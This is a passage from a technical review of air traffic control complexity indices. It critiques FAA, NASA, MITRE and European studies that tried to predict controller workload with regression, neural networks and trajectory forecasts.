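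The researchers calculated the complexity terms from the flight data that the FAA's sector alert used at the time, which gave each aircraft's position only once a minute. They fitted the weights by regression on 60 of the samples and kept the other 12 for testing, both for each of the four indices and for a unified index that used terms from all four.

On the 60 samples, all four indices matched the ratings better than the aircraft count did. The FAA's index did best for the four centers together, but the best index varied by center. The match was closest at Denver and weakest at Cleveland, so Kopardekar and Magyarits suggested that the indices might lack some factor that matters at Cleveland. The unified index did better than these four everywhere, as expected, because regression can give a useless term a weight near zero, so adding terms almost never worsens the fit to the data used to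 set the weights.

In the 60 samples used for fitting, the unified index had a correlation of 0.624 with the ratings, and the aircraft count had 0.479. The index therefore explained 39% of the variance in the ratings, and the count explained 23%. This gain of 16 percentage points is smaller than the 22 points in the Denver study of controllers' actions.

Disagreement among the raters also limits these figures. As many as six people rated the same two minutes of traffic, but the index has only one value for those two minutes. If three people answer 3 and three answer 5, the best possible prediction is 4, which is one point off every rating. Kopardekar and Magyarits do not report how closely the raters agreed, so it is unclear how much of the unexplained 61% a better index could have explained.

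The 12 test samples are a fairer check. Kopardekar and Magyarits report that 23.1% of the predictions matched the rating exactly and 62.7% were within one point. Both figures are too low because their totals include cases with no result. The error table covers all 1,080 cases that 12 samples could produce, but lists 205 as missing. Of the 875 cases with a result, 250 (28.6%) matched exactly and 678 (77.5%) were within one point.

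Few of the 205 gaps can be due to missing ratings, because fewer than 80 of a possible 6,480 ratings were missing from the whole study. In most of the gaps, the software must have failed to produce a value for the index, but the paper does not explain why. If this happened mainly in certain kinds of traffic, the 77.5% may not apply to that traffic.

The errors in the table average about one point, so the predictions are also not very precise on a seven-point scale. An index that always gave 4 would be within one point of every rating from 3 to 5. Kopardekar and Magyarits found larger errors for the aircraft count, so the index kept some of its advantage on traffic that was not used to set its weights. But the study averaged two samples per sector, so many of the test samples probably came from sectors and raters whose other samples were used to set the weights.

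### The Cleveland simulation

The FAA and NASA later ran a second study to find out why the index had done so poorly at Cleveland. *Airspace Complexity Measurement* (Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues, 2009) gives two further reasons for the study. New vertical separation rules had made more altitudes available, which might have changed what makes traffic hard to control. The raters in the first study had also only watched traffic, and the researchers wanted ratings from people who were controlling it.

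Six controllers and one supervisor from the Cleveland center took part. The controllers had an average of about 12 years' experience there. They worked simulated traffic in three sectors: Mansfield, a low sector with a MAP of 20, and the high sectors Ravenna and Bellaire, each with a MAP of 14. The researchers built four 75-minute scenarios by adding aircraft to recorded traffic. They ran each of these twice and a fifth scenario, with flights rerouted around bad weather, once. Every five minutes during the nine runs, the controllers rated the complexity from 1 to 7 on a keypad, giving 693 ratings in total.

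The researchers began with 52 variables. They removed those that added nothing significant and four that overlapped too much with others, and ended with an equation of 17 terms. The table shows the share of the variance in ratings that the index and the aircraft count explained in both studies:

| Cleveland sectors | Index, field study | Count, field study | Index, simulation | Count, simulation |
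|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

For all sectors together, the index improved by 37 percentage points between the two studies, and the aircraft count improved by 33. The complexity terms added a similar amount to the count's score in both studies, 19 points in the field study and 23 in the simulation. Most of the index's improvement therefore came from something that also improved the count.

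Kopardekar and colleagues suggest two such causes. The simulation used more accurate data on aircraft positions, and the raters were working the traffic themselves. The added traffic may have helped too, since a correlation is usually higher when the data cover a wider range. The simulation involved only three sectors and a handful of raters, which limited the differences between sectors and between people. The study changed all of these at once, so it cannot separate their effects. But the weak result at Cleveland in the first study may have come more from how the researchers measured traffic and collected ratings than from a missing complexity term.

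Kopardekar and colleagues fitted the equation to all 693 ratings and assessed it on the same ratings. The standard correction for its 17 terms lowers the explained variance only from 0.69 to 0.68, so the number of terms alone is not a serious problem. However, this correction assumes that the researchers chose the terms in advance and that the ratings are independent of one another.

The researchers selected the 17 terms from 52 by their statistical significance. At the 5% level they used, they could expect two or three of 52 worthless variables to look significant by chance. The ratings were also not independent. With three sectors, nine runs and 15 or 16 rating times per run, the study contained at most 432 different traffic situations. Many resembled one another, since most scenarios ran twice and traffic changes only gradually over five minutes.

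Three sectors are also too few to show how a sector's design affects complexity. Sector volume has one of the most significant weights in the equation, but it takes only three values in the data, so its weight could reflect any other lasting difference between the sectors. The equation may therefore describe these three sectors well but fail in others.

### Larger errors on the hardest traffic

The Cleveland equation was least accurate on the hardest traffic, where accuracy matters most for an alert. Its average error was smallest for ratings near 2 and generally grew as the ratings rose. Kopardekar and colleagues suggest this happened because the data contained many low ratings and few high ones, even though they had added aircraft to the scenarios. Their chart of the results stops at 13 or 14 aircraft, so the simulation had little or no traffic above the MAP of any of the three sectors.

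The overall accuracy figures don't show this weakness. About 94% of the equation's predictions were within one point of the controllers' ratings, and the other 41 of the 693 were off by more. If the controllers had given only 41 ratings of 6 or 7, the equation could have missed all of them by two points or more and still reached 94%.

More data on hard traffic would help, but regression itself also pulls predictions toward the average. Where the relation is a straight line, the average prediction for traffic with a given rating is

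average rating + R² × (given rating − average rating).

Suppose the average rating is 3 and controllers rate some traffic at 7. With the field study's explained variance of 0.39, the average prediction for that traffic is 3 + 0.39 × 4, or about 4.6. With the simulation's 0.69, it is about 5.8. An alert set to go off at a predicted 6 would miss much of this traffic in both cases. A lower threshold would catch more of it but would also trigger alerts for traffic that controllers find manageable.

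The aircraft count has the same problem. In the field study, the equation based on the count alone was

predicted rating = 1.97 + 0.165 × (aircraft count).

The formula predicts a rating of 4.9 for 18 aircraft, the highest value in the FAA's old table of MAPs, and would predict a 7 only with about 30 aircraft. Each additional aircraft raises the predicted rating by 0.165 in this formula but raised it by 0.39 in the simulation, so the effect of one more aircraft depended heavily on how the researchers collected the data.

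### Four common-sense tests

A close fit to the ratings does not guarantee that an index responds sensibly when the traffic changes. MITRE's researchers therefore set four conditions that any complexity measure should meet, which Masalonis and colleagues list:

1. Adding an aircraft should not reduce complexity.
2. Shrinking the airspace, or making all the aircraft in it faster, should not reduce complexity.
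3. Moving one aircraft farther from every other aircraft should not increase complexity.
4. The result should not depend on the position or direction of the coordinate axes.

The last condition rules out, for example, a plain variance of compass headings. Two aircraft on headings of 350 and 10 degrees are flying in nearly the same direction, but their headings differ numerically by 340 degrees. Rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees changes the headings to 80 and 100 degrees, and the variance almost disappears, although the traffic is the same.

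MITRE applied the conditions to one measure at a time. A weighted sum can break them even if every measure in it passes, because a negative weight reverses a measure's effect. The Cleveland equation has 17 terms, and ten of their weights are negative. One of the ten makes obvious sense, since a larger sector gives the controller more room. These are some of the other weights:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
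| Aircraft count | +0.316 |
| Aircraft with a predicted horizontal separation under 8 miles | +0.446 |
| Aircraft within 5 miles of another | −0.406 |
| Aircraft 5 to 10 miles from another | −0.151 |
| Climbing aircraft | −0.517 |
| Variation in speed relative to the average speed | −1.902 |
| Aircraft near the sector boundary | −1.275 |

**Climbing aircraft.** Kopardekar and colleagues describe this term in their table as the number of climbing aircraft. If so, each additional climbing aircraft raises the predicted rating by 0.316 through the aircraft count and lowers it by 0.517 through this term, a net fall of about 0.2, so the equation fails the first condition.

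The term is probably a proportion, however. It comes from Chatterji and Sridhar's index, and *Complexity Metric Comparison Study for Controller Workload Prediction in 4D Trajectory Management* (Toy, 2015), a Delft University of Technology thesis, lists it there as a ratio. Kopardekar and colleagues also call it a fraction when discussing their results. Suppose two of ten aircraft are climbing and an eleventh arrives, also climbing. The proportion rises from 20% to 27%, which subtracts only 0.04 from the predicted rating. The rating therefore still goes up by about 0.28, and the equation meets the first condition. But the equation still rates the same number of aircraft as easier to handle when more of them are climbing, and none of MITRE's four conditions covers that.

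This contradicts what controllers told Laudeman's and Wyndemere's researchers, and it conflicts with later evidence from Germany. Knorr and Walter (2011), of the FAA and the German air traffic control company DFS, found that climbing and descending aircraft contribute most to workload, mainly because their paths are harder to predict. Kopardekar and colleagues had described their results as consistent with earlier European studies, in which altitude changes also made traffic harder to handle. The results are consistent only in relating climbing to complexity, because in the Cleveland equation more climbing goes with lower complexity.

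**Close aircraft.** Suppose that two aircraft fly on parallel courses, one 2,000 feet above the other, with no other aircraft nearby. The distance between them affects three of the terms in the table, and each term counts both aircraft. If the rest of the equation stays the same, the pair changes the predicted rating by these amounts:

| Horizontal distance | Within 5 miles | 5 to 10 miles | Predicted under 8 miles | Total |
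|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | −0.81 | 0 | +0.89 | +0.08 |
| 7 miles | 0 | −0.30 | +0.89 | +0.59 |
| 9 miles | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 12 miles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted rating rises by half a point when the aircraft move from 4 to 7 miles apart, falls when they move to 9 miles, and rises again when they move to 12. Both rises break the third condition. The second condition may also fail. Shrinking the airspace raises the predicted rating through the weight for sector volume, but it also brings aircraft closer together, and the closeness terms may lower the rating.

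### How overlapping terms produce negative weights

A regression weight estimates how much one more unit of a term adds to the rating if all the other terms stay the same. In real traffic, they rarely do. An aircraft with a neighbor within 5 miles almost always also counts as having one within 8 miles horizontally. For such an aircraft, the two weights nearly cancel out (0.446 − 0.406 = 0.04), and two weights of +0.02 would add the same total. The two pairs of weights give different results only for aircraft that meet one condition but not the other, so these aircraft determine how the regression divides the effect between the two terms.

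Two terms for aircraft headings are an even clearer case. Wyndemere's measure of how far traffic departs from the sector's long axis has a positive weight, while the same measure without the adjustment for narrow sectors has a negative one. The weights make sense only together, so neither shows by itself whether flying across the sector makes the traffic easier or harder.

Kopardekar and colleagues checked for overlap among the terms and removed any with a variance inflation factor above 10. This limit is common, but a term can stay in the equation even if the other terms account for as much as 90% of its variation.

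Overlap alone may not explain all the negative weights. It usually makes weights uncertain, but the weights for climbing aircraft and for aircraft within 5 miles are more than three standard errors from zero. These standard errors are too small by an unknown amount, because successive ratings are similar. Wyndemere's earlier regression, on different data, also gave negative weights to the variety of speeds and to nearness to the boundary, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the signs of those two weights.

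Some of the negative weights may therefore reflect real features of the traffic. The controller may have already separated aircraft that are close together but at different altitudes, and these could need less attention than two aircraft whose paths are still uncertain. Or the sector with the most climbing aircraft may have been easier for some other reason. Neither study tested these explanations.

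The signs matter little for predicting ratings of similar traffic, in which the terms still rise and fall together, but they matter more to someone using the equation to decide what to change. If a traffic manager kept some flights from climbing through a sector, the index would rise, although the controller would probably have less to do. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) similarly criticizes regression because it does not easily show which factors contribute most to workload.

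### Which terms matter at which center

With fewer overlapping terms, the weights are easier to interpret. Masalonis and colleagues narrowed the 41 measures in the four indices, plus a few basic facts about each sector and its traffic, to 12 measures. Besides the four common-sense conditions, they considered how well each measure predicted the field study's ratings, how far ahead the software could forecast it, and whether it duplicated another measure. Fewer measures would also be easier to explain to staff and faster to calculate.

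Eight of the 12 came from Wyndemere's index. Masalonis and colleagues think these did well because Wyndemere put them on a common scale and often used the highest value over a period instead of the value at one moment. The other four were the number of aircraft changing speed, the aircraft count, the sector's volume and its MAP. The MAP is an unusual input for an index that might replace a count-based alert, but it probably helped because it already included local staff's judgment of how much traffic the sector could handle.

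The researchers used the 12 measures to predict how people in the field study rated the traffic's complexity, from 1 to 7, and how many controllers they said it required, from one to three. Their model gave each answer a probability, and the researchers scored the model by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the answers people chose. For example, if the chosen answers in two cases had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the score would be √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.32. A model that gave all seven complexity ratings the same probability would score 1/7, or 0.14.

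To see which measures mattered at each center, the researchers removed them one at a time and recorded how much the score fell. It never fell by as much as a tenth. Removing any of four measures made almost no difference at any center: speed changes, altitude changes, the angle at which aircraft converge, and the number of other aircraft near a conflict. Five of the remaining eight describe the amount of traffic or the room for it (two versions of the aircraft count, density, volume and the MAP). The other three are pairs of aircraft close together, conflicts near a boundary, and how far traffic departs from the sector's long axis.

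The Cleveland simulation gave similar results. The two most significant terms were the aircraft count and the measure of how far traffic departs from the long axis of the sector. In both analyses, altitude changes did not add to the difficulty once the other terms were in the model, although controllers regard them as important. This does not show that altitude changes are easy to handle, because the other terms may already cover their effect.

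The importance of the measures also varied from center to center. Density, for example, contributed more at Cleveland and, at least for the number of controllers, at Atlanta. Masalonis and colleagues suggest this may be because density varies more at those centers. A measure that hardly changes in the data cannot explain much, even if a change in it would have a large effect.

They then compared one general model for all four centers with versions fitted to each center. The local versions were more accurate everywhere, and the improvement was statistically significant in every case except the complexity rating at Denver. But the differences were small. Masalonis and colleagues concluded that the FAA could probably start with a single set of measures for the whole country.

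Toy takes the stricter view that the weights in Chatterji and Sridhar's index are valid only for the sector they were fitted to. The MITRE comparison does not settle this, because it compared centers, each of which contains many different sectors. Its general model also included some local information, namely each sector's volume and MAP. In addition, the researchers counted a predicted complexity rating as correct if it was within one point, which can hide differences between models. If traffic was rated 6, a local model that predicted 6 and a general one that predicted 5 would both be correct, but only the local model would trigger an alert with a threshold of 6.

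Fitting new weights for every sector would require ratings from every sector, including ratings of its hardest traffic. *Optimal Riemannian quantization with an application to air traffic analysis* (2018) describes the need to adjust the weights as a drawback of dynamic density and proposes a method without them. A computer sorts traffic into groups of similar situations, and experts then assign a workload level to each group. The method still depends on human judgment, but the experts judge whole situations and don't have to estimate how much a climb or a close pair of aircraft adds on its own.

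## What traffic data leave out: routes, intentions and working methods

The index that Laudeman and colleagues tested at Denver leaves out one term of their general formula:

Dynamic density = (weighted complexity terms) + (aircraft count) + (controller intent)

Controller intent is the reason behind an instruction. Radar data show that an aircraft descended but not why. The controller may have been bringing it down to the altitude every flight on that route uses, or may have spent minutes working out that a descent was the only safe way past two other aircraft. Both descents add one to the altitude-change term, although the second required far more thought from the controller.

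Laudeman and colleagues dropped the intent term from the index because they expected that its values would be difficult to find and check in an experiment and "virtually impossible" to find and check in daily operations. They therefore limited their measure of workload to behavior that an observer could see, so neither the index nor the workload measure included the controller's reasoning. They argued that the index could still be useful if it accounted for enough of the observed activity, and it accounted for about half.

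Radar data don't include pilots' requests for turbulence reports in bad weather. Researchers could account for these requests by adding a weather term, but they could not do the same for intent, which no instrument records.

### How routes simplify traffic

Controllers also know a good deal about their airspace that nobody could work out from aircraft positions and speeds. Histon, Hansman and colleagues described in 2002 how controllers use this knowledge to simplify traffic. One of the most important simplifications is the standard flow, a stream of aircraft that enter and leave the sector at the usual points, follow the usual route and altitudes, and need the usual coordination with neighboring sectors. The controller handles these aircraft by routine and looks for exceptions. Where two flows merge, the controller only has to check whether two aircraft will reach the merge point at about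 the same time, not whether they could conflict anywhere in the sector. Controllers also divide traffic into groups that cannot interfere with each other, for example by altitude. Dividing twelve aircraft into three such groups of four reduces the number of pairs that could conflict from 66 to 18.

A purely geometric index gives the same score to any two sets of aircraft with the same positions, speeds and headings, whether the aircraft are following familiar routes or each flying their own path. Wyndemere's measure of how far traffic departs from the sector's long axis is a partial exception, which may be why it did well in both the Cleveland simulation and MITRE's analysis. But it allows for only one main direction per sector, so an aircraft on a well-used crossing route scores the same as one on no route at all.

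Li and Hansman (2009), in *Experimental Studies of Cognitively Based Air Traffic Control Complexity Metrics*, tested the effect of routes in two simulations with student controllers. In the second, 29 students each worked six runs with a storm moving across the airspace. After each run, the researchers paused a replay at five points and asked the students to mark the aircraft that made the situation complex. In both simulations, the students marked aircraft off the standard routes (more than 2 miles away or not flying along them) significantly more often than aircraft on them.

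This supports Histon's account, but difficulty was also part of the reason aircraft were off their routes. In half of the storm runs the routes were fixed, so the students had to steer aircraft off them to avoid the weather. Some of these aircraft may have seemed complex because of the storm, or because the student was already busy with them. If leaving a route does make an aircraft harder to handle, MITRE's third common-sense condition needs an exception, because moving an aircraft farther from all the others could increase complexity by taking it off its route.

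Routes can also take work to maintain. In the other half of the storm runs, the students could shift the route around the storm. They took significantly longer to accept arriving aircraft in these runs, probably because they also had to plan and move the route, but their workload ratings and errors did not change significantly.

Li and Hansman proposed a modified aircraft count to reflect such factors. Each aircraft would add its own amount of complexity, depending for example on whether it belongs to a standard flow, and the total would then be adjusted for conditions in the whole sector.

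### Uncertain climbs and descents

Two aircraft can have the same position and speed but differ in how well the controller can predict where they will go next. Knorr and Walter, in *Trajectory Uncertainty and the Impact on Sector Complexity and Workload*, argue that this difference in predictability is the main reason climbing and descending aircraft take controllers more effort than level ones. They drew on the introduction of new software that predicts aircraft paths and warns of conflicts at the German center in Karlsruhe.

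An aircraft's rate of climb depends strongly on its weight, which the software did not have. It also had no data on exactly when a pilot would begin a climb or turn after an instruction, and the controller did not know this either. In one example, an Airbus A320 was off its predicted altitude by more than 1,000 feet, the vertical separation controllers usually have to keep. A Boeing 737 followed its prediction closely until it climbed in steps, and its predicted time at 40,000 feet was then about five minutes off.

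Controllers often wait for more information before acting on a possible conflict, because the aircraft may pass safely without intervention. While they wait, they have to keep watching both aircraft. Controllers at Karlsruhe said that this uncertainty added to their workload even when they took no measurable action. The Denver study counted actions, so it would have missed this effort.

The evidence for a link to workload comes from these accounts. Knorr and Walter's data show errors in the software's predictions, which may overstate how uncertain the controllers were. Controllers often predicted climbs better than the software because they knew how particular airlines flew the same routes every day. An early version of the software added to their work because they kept questioning its warnings, and they had to turn off the part based on altitude.

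The Croatian simulations by Andraši and colleagues offer some indirect support. Some simulated aircraft followed paths agreed in advance, including the time at each point. The share of these aircraft was the only one of 20 indicators that the best neural network used in every round of the search. However, the simulator could also clear these paths of conflicts beforehand, so predictability may not have been their only advantage.

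Knorr and Walter propose adding uncertainty to an existing index. They surround each aircraft's predicted position with an ellipsoid, whose three axes (a, b and c) depend on how widely past flights varied in altitude, along the path and to the side. Its volume is (4/3)πabc. The complexity of a traffic situation T is then

C(T) = F(T) + V(T) − K,

where F is the score from the existing index, V is the total volume of the ellipsoids, and K is a constant that makes C equal to F under present conditions. If better data from the aircraft halved all three axes, each volume would shrink to an eighth and the complexity score would fall, although the traffic itself was the same. The formula is still only a sketch. It adds a volume to a score without a weight to convert one into the other, and Knorr and Walter did not test it against workload.

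### How controllers adapt to load

Controllers change how they work as traffic grows, which complicates any index fitted to their actions or ratings. *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load* (1978) describes how, as demand rises, controllers delay overload by relying more on methods that take less effort for a given task and by relaxing some of the standards they had set for themselves. Workload therefore both influences the choice of method and depends on it.

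Suppose a controller gives each aircraft three instructions, including one for a fuel-saving shortcut, but drops the shortcut when ten or more aircraft are in the sector. Nine aircraft then receive 27 instructions and twelve receive 24. An index fitted to instruction counts would rate the busier traffic as easier. The controller's own workload rating might not rise much either, because dropping the shortcuts has kept the effort bearable. But the controller now has fewer optional tasks left to drop if three more aircraft arrive. Neither the instruction count nor the rating measures this loss of reserve, which matters to a traffic manager deciding whether to let more flights in.

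Li and Hansman's students seem to have adapted too. In heavier traffic, the share of aircraft they marked as complex fell more quickly with distance from other aircraft. Li and Hansman suggest the students concentrated on immediate problems because they had less capacity to think ahead.

Experienced controllers do much of their work before the aircraft involved arrive. Sanderson, Mooij and Neal (2007), in *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload*, had 21 professional controllers work three half-hour sessions in an Australian simulator and rate their workload every two minutes. An existing task-load formula explained 38% of the variance in the ratings, and refitting its factors raised this only to 40%. When the controllers then watched a video of each session, they explained their ratings more by the traffic they were expecting than by the traffic already on their radio frequency.

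Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*, reviewed the research and concluded that modeling workload effectively requires first modeling the strategies controllers use to regulate it.

Ratings can also be missing just when the load is highest. In the Croatian simulations, ten controllers should have given 2,250 ratings but gave only 1,997. Of those missing, 57 were from scenarios so hard that some controllers could not finish them. Controllers missed another 146 by not responding in time, sometimes because they were concentrating on the traffic.

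### Learning from decisions to split sectors

Researchers can avoid ratings by looking at how centers used their sectors, since centers merge quiet sectors and split busy ones. In *Analysis of a Workload Model Learned from Past Sector Operations*, Gianazza (2017) treated workload in a sector as low when the center had merged it with others, normal when the sector operated on its own, and high when the center had split it into smaller ones. Many such records exist, and researchers can use them without disturbing anyone.

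Gianazza took about 148,000 samples from two weeks of traffic at the five French centers in October 2016. His model used six measurements: the sector's volume, the aircraft count, the traffic due to enter within 15 minutes and within an hour, the average rate of climb or descent, and the number of crossing paths. It combined several thousand small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

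Gianazza trained such a model on one week and tested it on another, in roughly the same sectors, and it put 82% of cases in the right category. In sectors absent from the training data, it was right in 76% of cases and identified 81% of the high-workload cases. Always choosing one of the two most common categories would have been right in only about 39% of cases.

The model thus seems to carry over to other French sectors, but the test was easier than it sounds. Different merged sectors can include some of the same smaller sectors, so a "new" sector could contain much of the same airspace as the training data. The training and test cases also came from the same two weeks.

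The model did worse on elementary sectors, the smallest units, which a center cannot split. It identified only 51% of their normal-workload cases. Its overall accuracy there was 82%, but the results imply that nearly four fifths of the cases were low workload, so always answering "low" would have scored almost as well. The records contain no high-workload cases for elementary sectors, because high workload is defined by splitting. Yet warnings matter most in these sectors, because the center cannot relieve an overload by splitting them.

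Decisions to split sectors may not reflect workload alone either. A center might keep sectors merged because it is short of staff, or split them early as a precaution, and the model would learn these habits too. If supervisors based their decisions mainly on the aircraft count, so would the model's predictions be. Gianazza cautions that the model is not purely one of the controller's mental workload. In his data, for instance, the typical rate of climb or descent was about the same in all three categories, although he thinks climbs and descents probably add to workload.

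### Networks trained on ratings

Other researchers kept the ratings but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The network built by Andraši and colleagues explained 61% of the variance in the Croatian controllers' ratings, compared with 56% for a linear model. This small advantage is doubtful, because the researchers chose the network from thousands of candidates and included its training data in the comparison.

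The remaining error was attributed to inconsistent raters. Four controllers scored the same traffic anywhere from 2 to 5, while an almost empty sector and one with 12 aircraft both received a 1. As in the field study at the four US centers, such disagreement limits how well any index can match the ratings. Better traffic data could still improve the results, since none of the 20 indicators measured whether aircraft were following standard routes.

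Pang, Hu and colleagues, in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, had their network learn from the layout of the traffic instead of a list of complexity terms. They represented the traffic as a graph, in which each aircraft is a point and the links between points depend on the distance between aircraft. The network used three minutes of these graphs to predict a workload rating from 1 to 7. Six retired controllers supplied the ratings while working simulated arrivals at Phoenix, in three runs of 25 minutes each. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

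| Method | Up to 6 aircraft | Up to 21 aircraft | Up to 21 aircraft, with unusual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with aircraft count | 30.6 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Linear model with count and separation between aircraft | 33.1 | 38.3 | 35.0 |
| Simple neural network | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.9 |
| Best graph network | 54.5 | 74.0 | 69.5 |

The graph network did far better than the count, but these figures are based on few real ratings. Each controller gave only three ratings per run, at most 54 in total, and the researchers filled in the values between them to get one every five seconds. They also moved the three-minute window forward by only five seconds at a time, so neighboring examples were almost identical. If some of these ended up in the training data and others in the test data, the network could score well by recognizing a run from its training data.

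Pang and colleagues also had the network produce a range of ratings, intended to contain the right one 95% of the time. The range typically covered about five of the seven levels, so it is of little use for judging whether a controller is overloaded. In the busier runs, it also tended to miss the right rating more than 5% of the time. The method guarantees the 95% rate only if new data resemble the data used to set the range. A statistical test clearly rejected this assumption, but the researchers misread the result as confirming it.

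*Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) predicts interactions between aircraft instead of workload ratings. Researchers from the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter identified pairs of aircraft that were relevant to each other in a large record of past traffic. Their method combines this record with live estimates of arrival times. Because the pairs come from real operations, the forecasts may reflect some of the route structure that geometric indices omit. The researchers caution that complexity measures may not carry over from one sector to another, since each sector has its own shape, procedures and traffic flows.

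None of these studies shows a learned model beating a simple index in sectors that were new to it. Gianazza tested new sectors but did not report how well the aircraft count alone would have done. Pang's and Andraši's teams compared their networks with simpler models, but only in the airspace used for training.

Learned models are also harder to explain. With a weighted sum, a traffic manager can see that three turning aircraft contributed 6.5 of the 24 points in the earlier example. Several thousand decision trees, or the internal weights of a neural network, provide no such breakdown. Gianazza had to plot the measurements for individual sectors to check whether higher values went with higher workload. A weighted sum explains less, however, if its terms overlap and have misleading signs, as in the Cleveland equation. With a learned model, a traffic manager could still delete a flight from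 the data and rerun the model to see how much the predicted workload falls. That estimate would be reliable only if the model were accurate for the altered traffic, which may not resemble anything in its training data.

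## Forecasting complexity up to two hours ahead

Most of these tests compared an index with the workload at the same moment. A traffic manager needs a forecast of the index an hour or more ahead, while there is still time to hold flights on the ground. The look-ahead time is the time between a forecast and the moment it describes.

To forecast an index, a computer first predicts every flight's trajectory, which is its position, altitude and speed minute by minute. It then calculates each complexity term from the predicted positions, as if they were radar data. The FAA's *Primer on TFMS Trajectories* describes how the national system predicts trajectories. An airline's schedule usually gives only the two cities, the times and the type of aircraft, so the system has to infer the route. It first calculates a trajectory about 23 hours before departure and refines it as new data arrive.

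### Why complexity terms are harder to forecast than counts

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute, are due to cross at right angles in the middle of a sector. If one is two minutes late, they come no closer than about 11 miles, outside the 10-mile limit NASA's software used for conflicts. The forecast conflict disappears, but both aircraft are still in the sector, so the count doesn't change. In the earlier example with ten aircraft, removing the one conflict would lower the score of 24.0 by 3.7 points. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* points out that a delay of a few minutes can also create a conflict that nobody forecast.

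The UK researchers compared predicted with actual arrival times and chose a standard deviation of five minutes for the error at each point on a route. If the errors of two aircraft are independent and normally distributed, the gap between their arrivals has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about seven minutes. The two aircraft in the example come within 10 miles only if the gap is under 1.8 minutes, which has about a 20% chance of happening. If the sector takes 12 minutes to cross, each aircraft has a 77% chance of being in it at the forecast minute. Errors in the count also partly cancel, since one aircraft may arrive late while another is late to leave.

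Closeness is just as sensitive, because an aircraft at this speed covers 5 miles in less than 40 seconds. The heading-change term counts a turn only in the interval when it happens, and many turns are not in the flight plan because controllers order them on the spot. Sridhar and colleagues cite these missing controller actions as one source of error in their forecasts.

*Impact of uncertainty on the prediction of airspace complexity of congested sectors* (Sridhar and Kulkarni, 2009) uses a worst-case analysis to identify the aircraft whose trajectory errors add most to the workload. These aircraft enter a crowded sector at particular places and altitudes. If nobody can reduce their trajectory errors, the FAA may have to limit traffic from these directions.

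### Errors in forecast counts

Forecasts of aircraft counts are also uncertain. *Measuring Uncertainty in Airspace Demand Predictions for Traffic Flow Management Applications* (Wanke, Callaham and colleagues, 2003) analyzes MITRE's record of more than 400 million forecasts of peak counts in 754 US sectors. When the forecast for a sector with mixed traffic was eight aircraft, the standard deviation of the error rose from 2 aircraft at 15 minutes ahead to almost 4 at five hours ahead. Long-range forecasts also tended to be too low, mainly because many private flights had not yet filed a plan. Forecasts were least certain for sectors that mostly handle departures, because departure times are hard to predict.

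For a mixed sector with a MAP of 8, a forecast of 6 aircraft raises no alert, but the chance that demand would exceed 8 was 12% when the forecast was made 15 minutes ahead, 28% at one hour and 41% at two hours. A forecast of 11 was more dependable, since demand had an 80% chance of exceeding the MAP even at two hours.

Overload forecasts are hard to test because traffic managers act on them. When the forecast was five aircraft above the MAP, the actual count averaged only one above it, presumably because traffic managers had intervened. Wanke and colleagues therefore used only forecasts at least seven aircraft below the MAP, where intervention was unlikely. This limited them to forecasts of at most 11 aircraft, although most US sectors had a MAP between 12 and 18. Complexity forecasts have the same problem, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the recorded traffic if traffic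 managers act on it.

### The Fort Worth forecasts

Sridhar and colleagues tested forecasts of dynamic density at the Fort Worth center, using NASA software that combined radar tracks, flight plans, wind forecasts and models of aircraft performance. One of the sectors, Paxto-High, handles arrivals for Dallas/Fort Worth, departures from Houston and flights passing through. Five-minute forecasts closely matched the sector's actual dynamic density, but 20-minute forecasts did not.

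The main cause was missing aircraft. The center's computer supplied radar tracks only up to about 50 miles beyond its boundary, or roughly six minutes of flight. Many of the aircraft that would be in Paxto-High 20 minutes later were still farther out. The researchers then added data from the national system for aircraft up to 250 miles away, about 30 minutes of flight. The table gives the average error of the 20-minute forecasts for ten sectors, calculated as the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low:

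| Sectors | Center's own data | With data from neighboring centers |
|---|---|---|
| Four arrival sectors | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Five departure sectors | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| Paxto-High | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| All ten | 9.9 | 7.2 |

Forecasts for the departure sectors improved little because the software did not predict a flight's path until its first radar track appeared. Aircraft still on the ground were missing from the forecast, however far the radar data reached. In the worst departure sector, the average error fell only from 25.4 to 23.9. NASA was already changing the software to include departures.

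If the forecasts used the controllers' weights, as the Denver comparison did, an average error of 7.2 is equivalent to missing about seven aircraft in steady cruise. A constant shortfall is easy to correct by adding the same amount to every forecast. The scatter around it is harder to remove, and for the ten sectors together its standard deviation fell only from 10.2 to 9.5. These errors measure only how well the software forecast the index, and any mismatch between the index and the controller's workload is a further source of error.

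### Two-hour forecasts at four centers

In the field study at four centers, Kopardekar and Magyarits calculated the complexity terms from forecasts made up to 120 minutes before each traffic sample and compared the results with controllers' ratings. They first used the equation they had fitted to present traffic, which predicted the ratings less well than the aircraft count did. The equation's highest forecast appears to have been about 17, although the rating scale ended at 7.

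The weights were wrong for uncertain data. Suppose a forecast term equals its true value plus an unrelated error. For a single term, the best weight is then

forecast weight = present weight × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the error. If E is three times V, the weight should fall to a quarter. The original equation instead gave a conflict forecast two hours ahead the same weight as one already visible on radar.

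Kopardekar and Magyarits then fitted a new equation to the forecast values, adding look-ahead time as a term. Its results had a correlation of 0.633 with the ratings and explained 40% of their variance. An equation based on the forecast aircraft count had a correlation of 0.411 and explained 17%. The new equation's forecasts changed little with look-ahead time, which the researchers regarded as an advantage.

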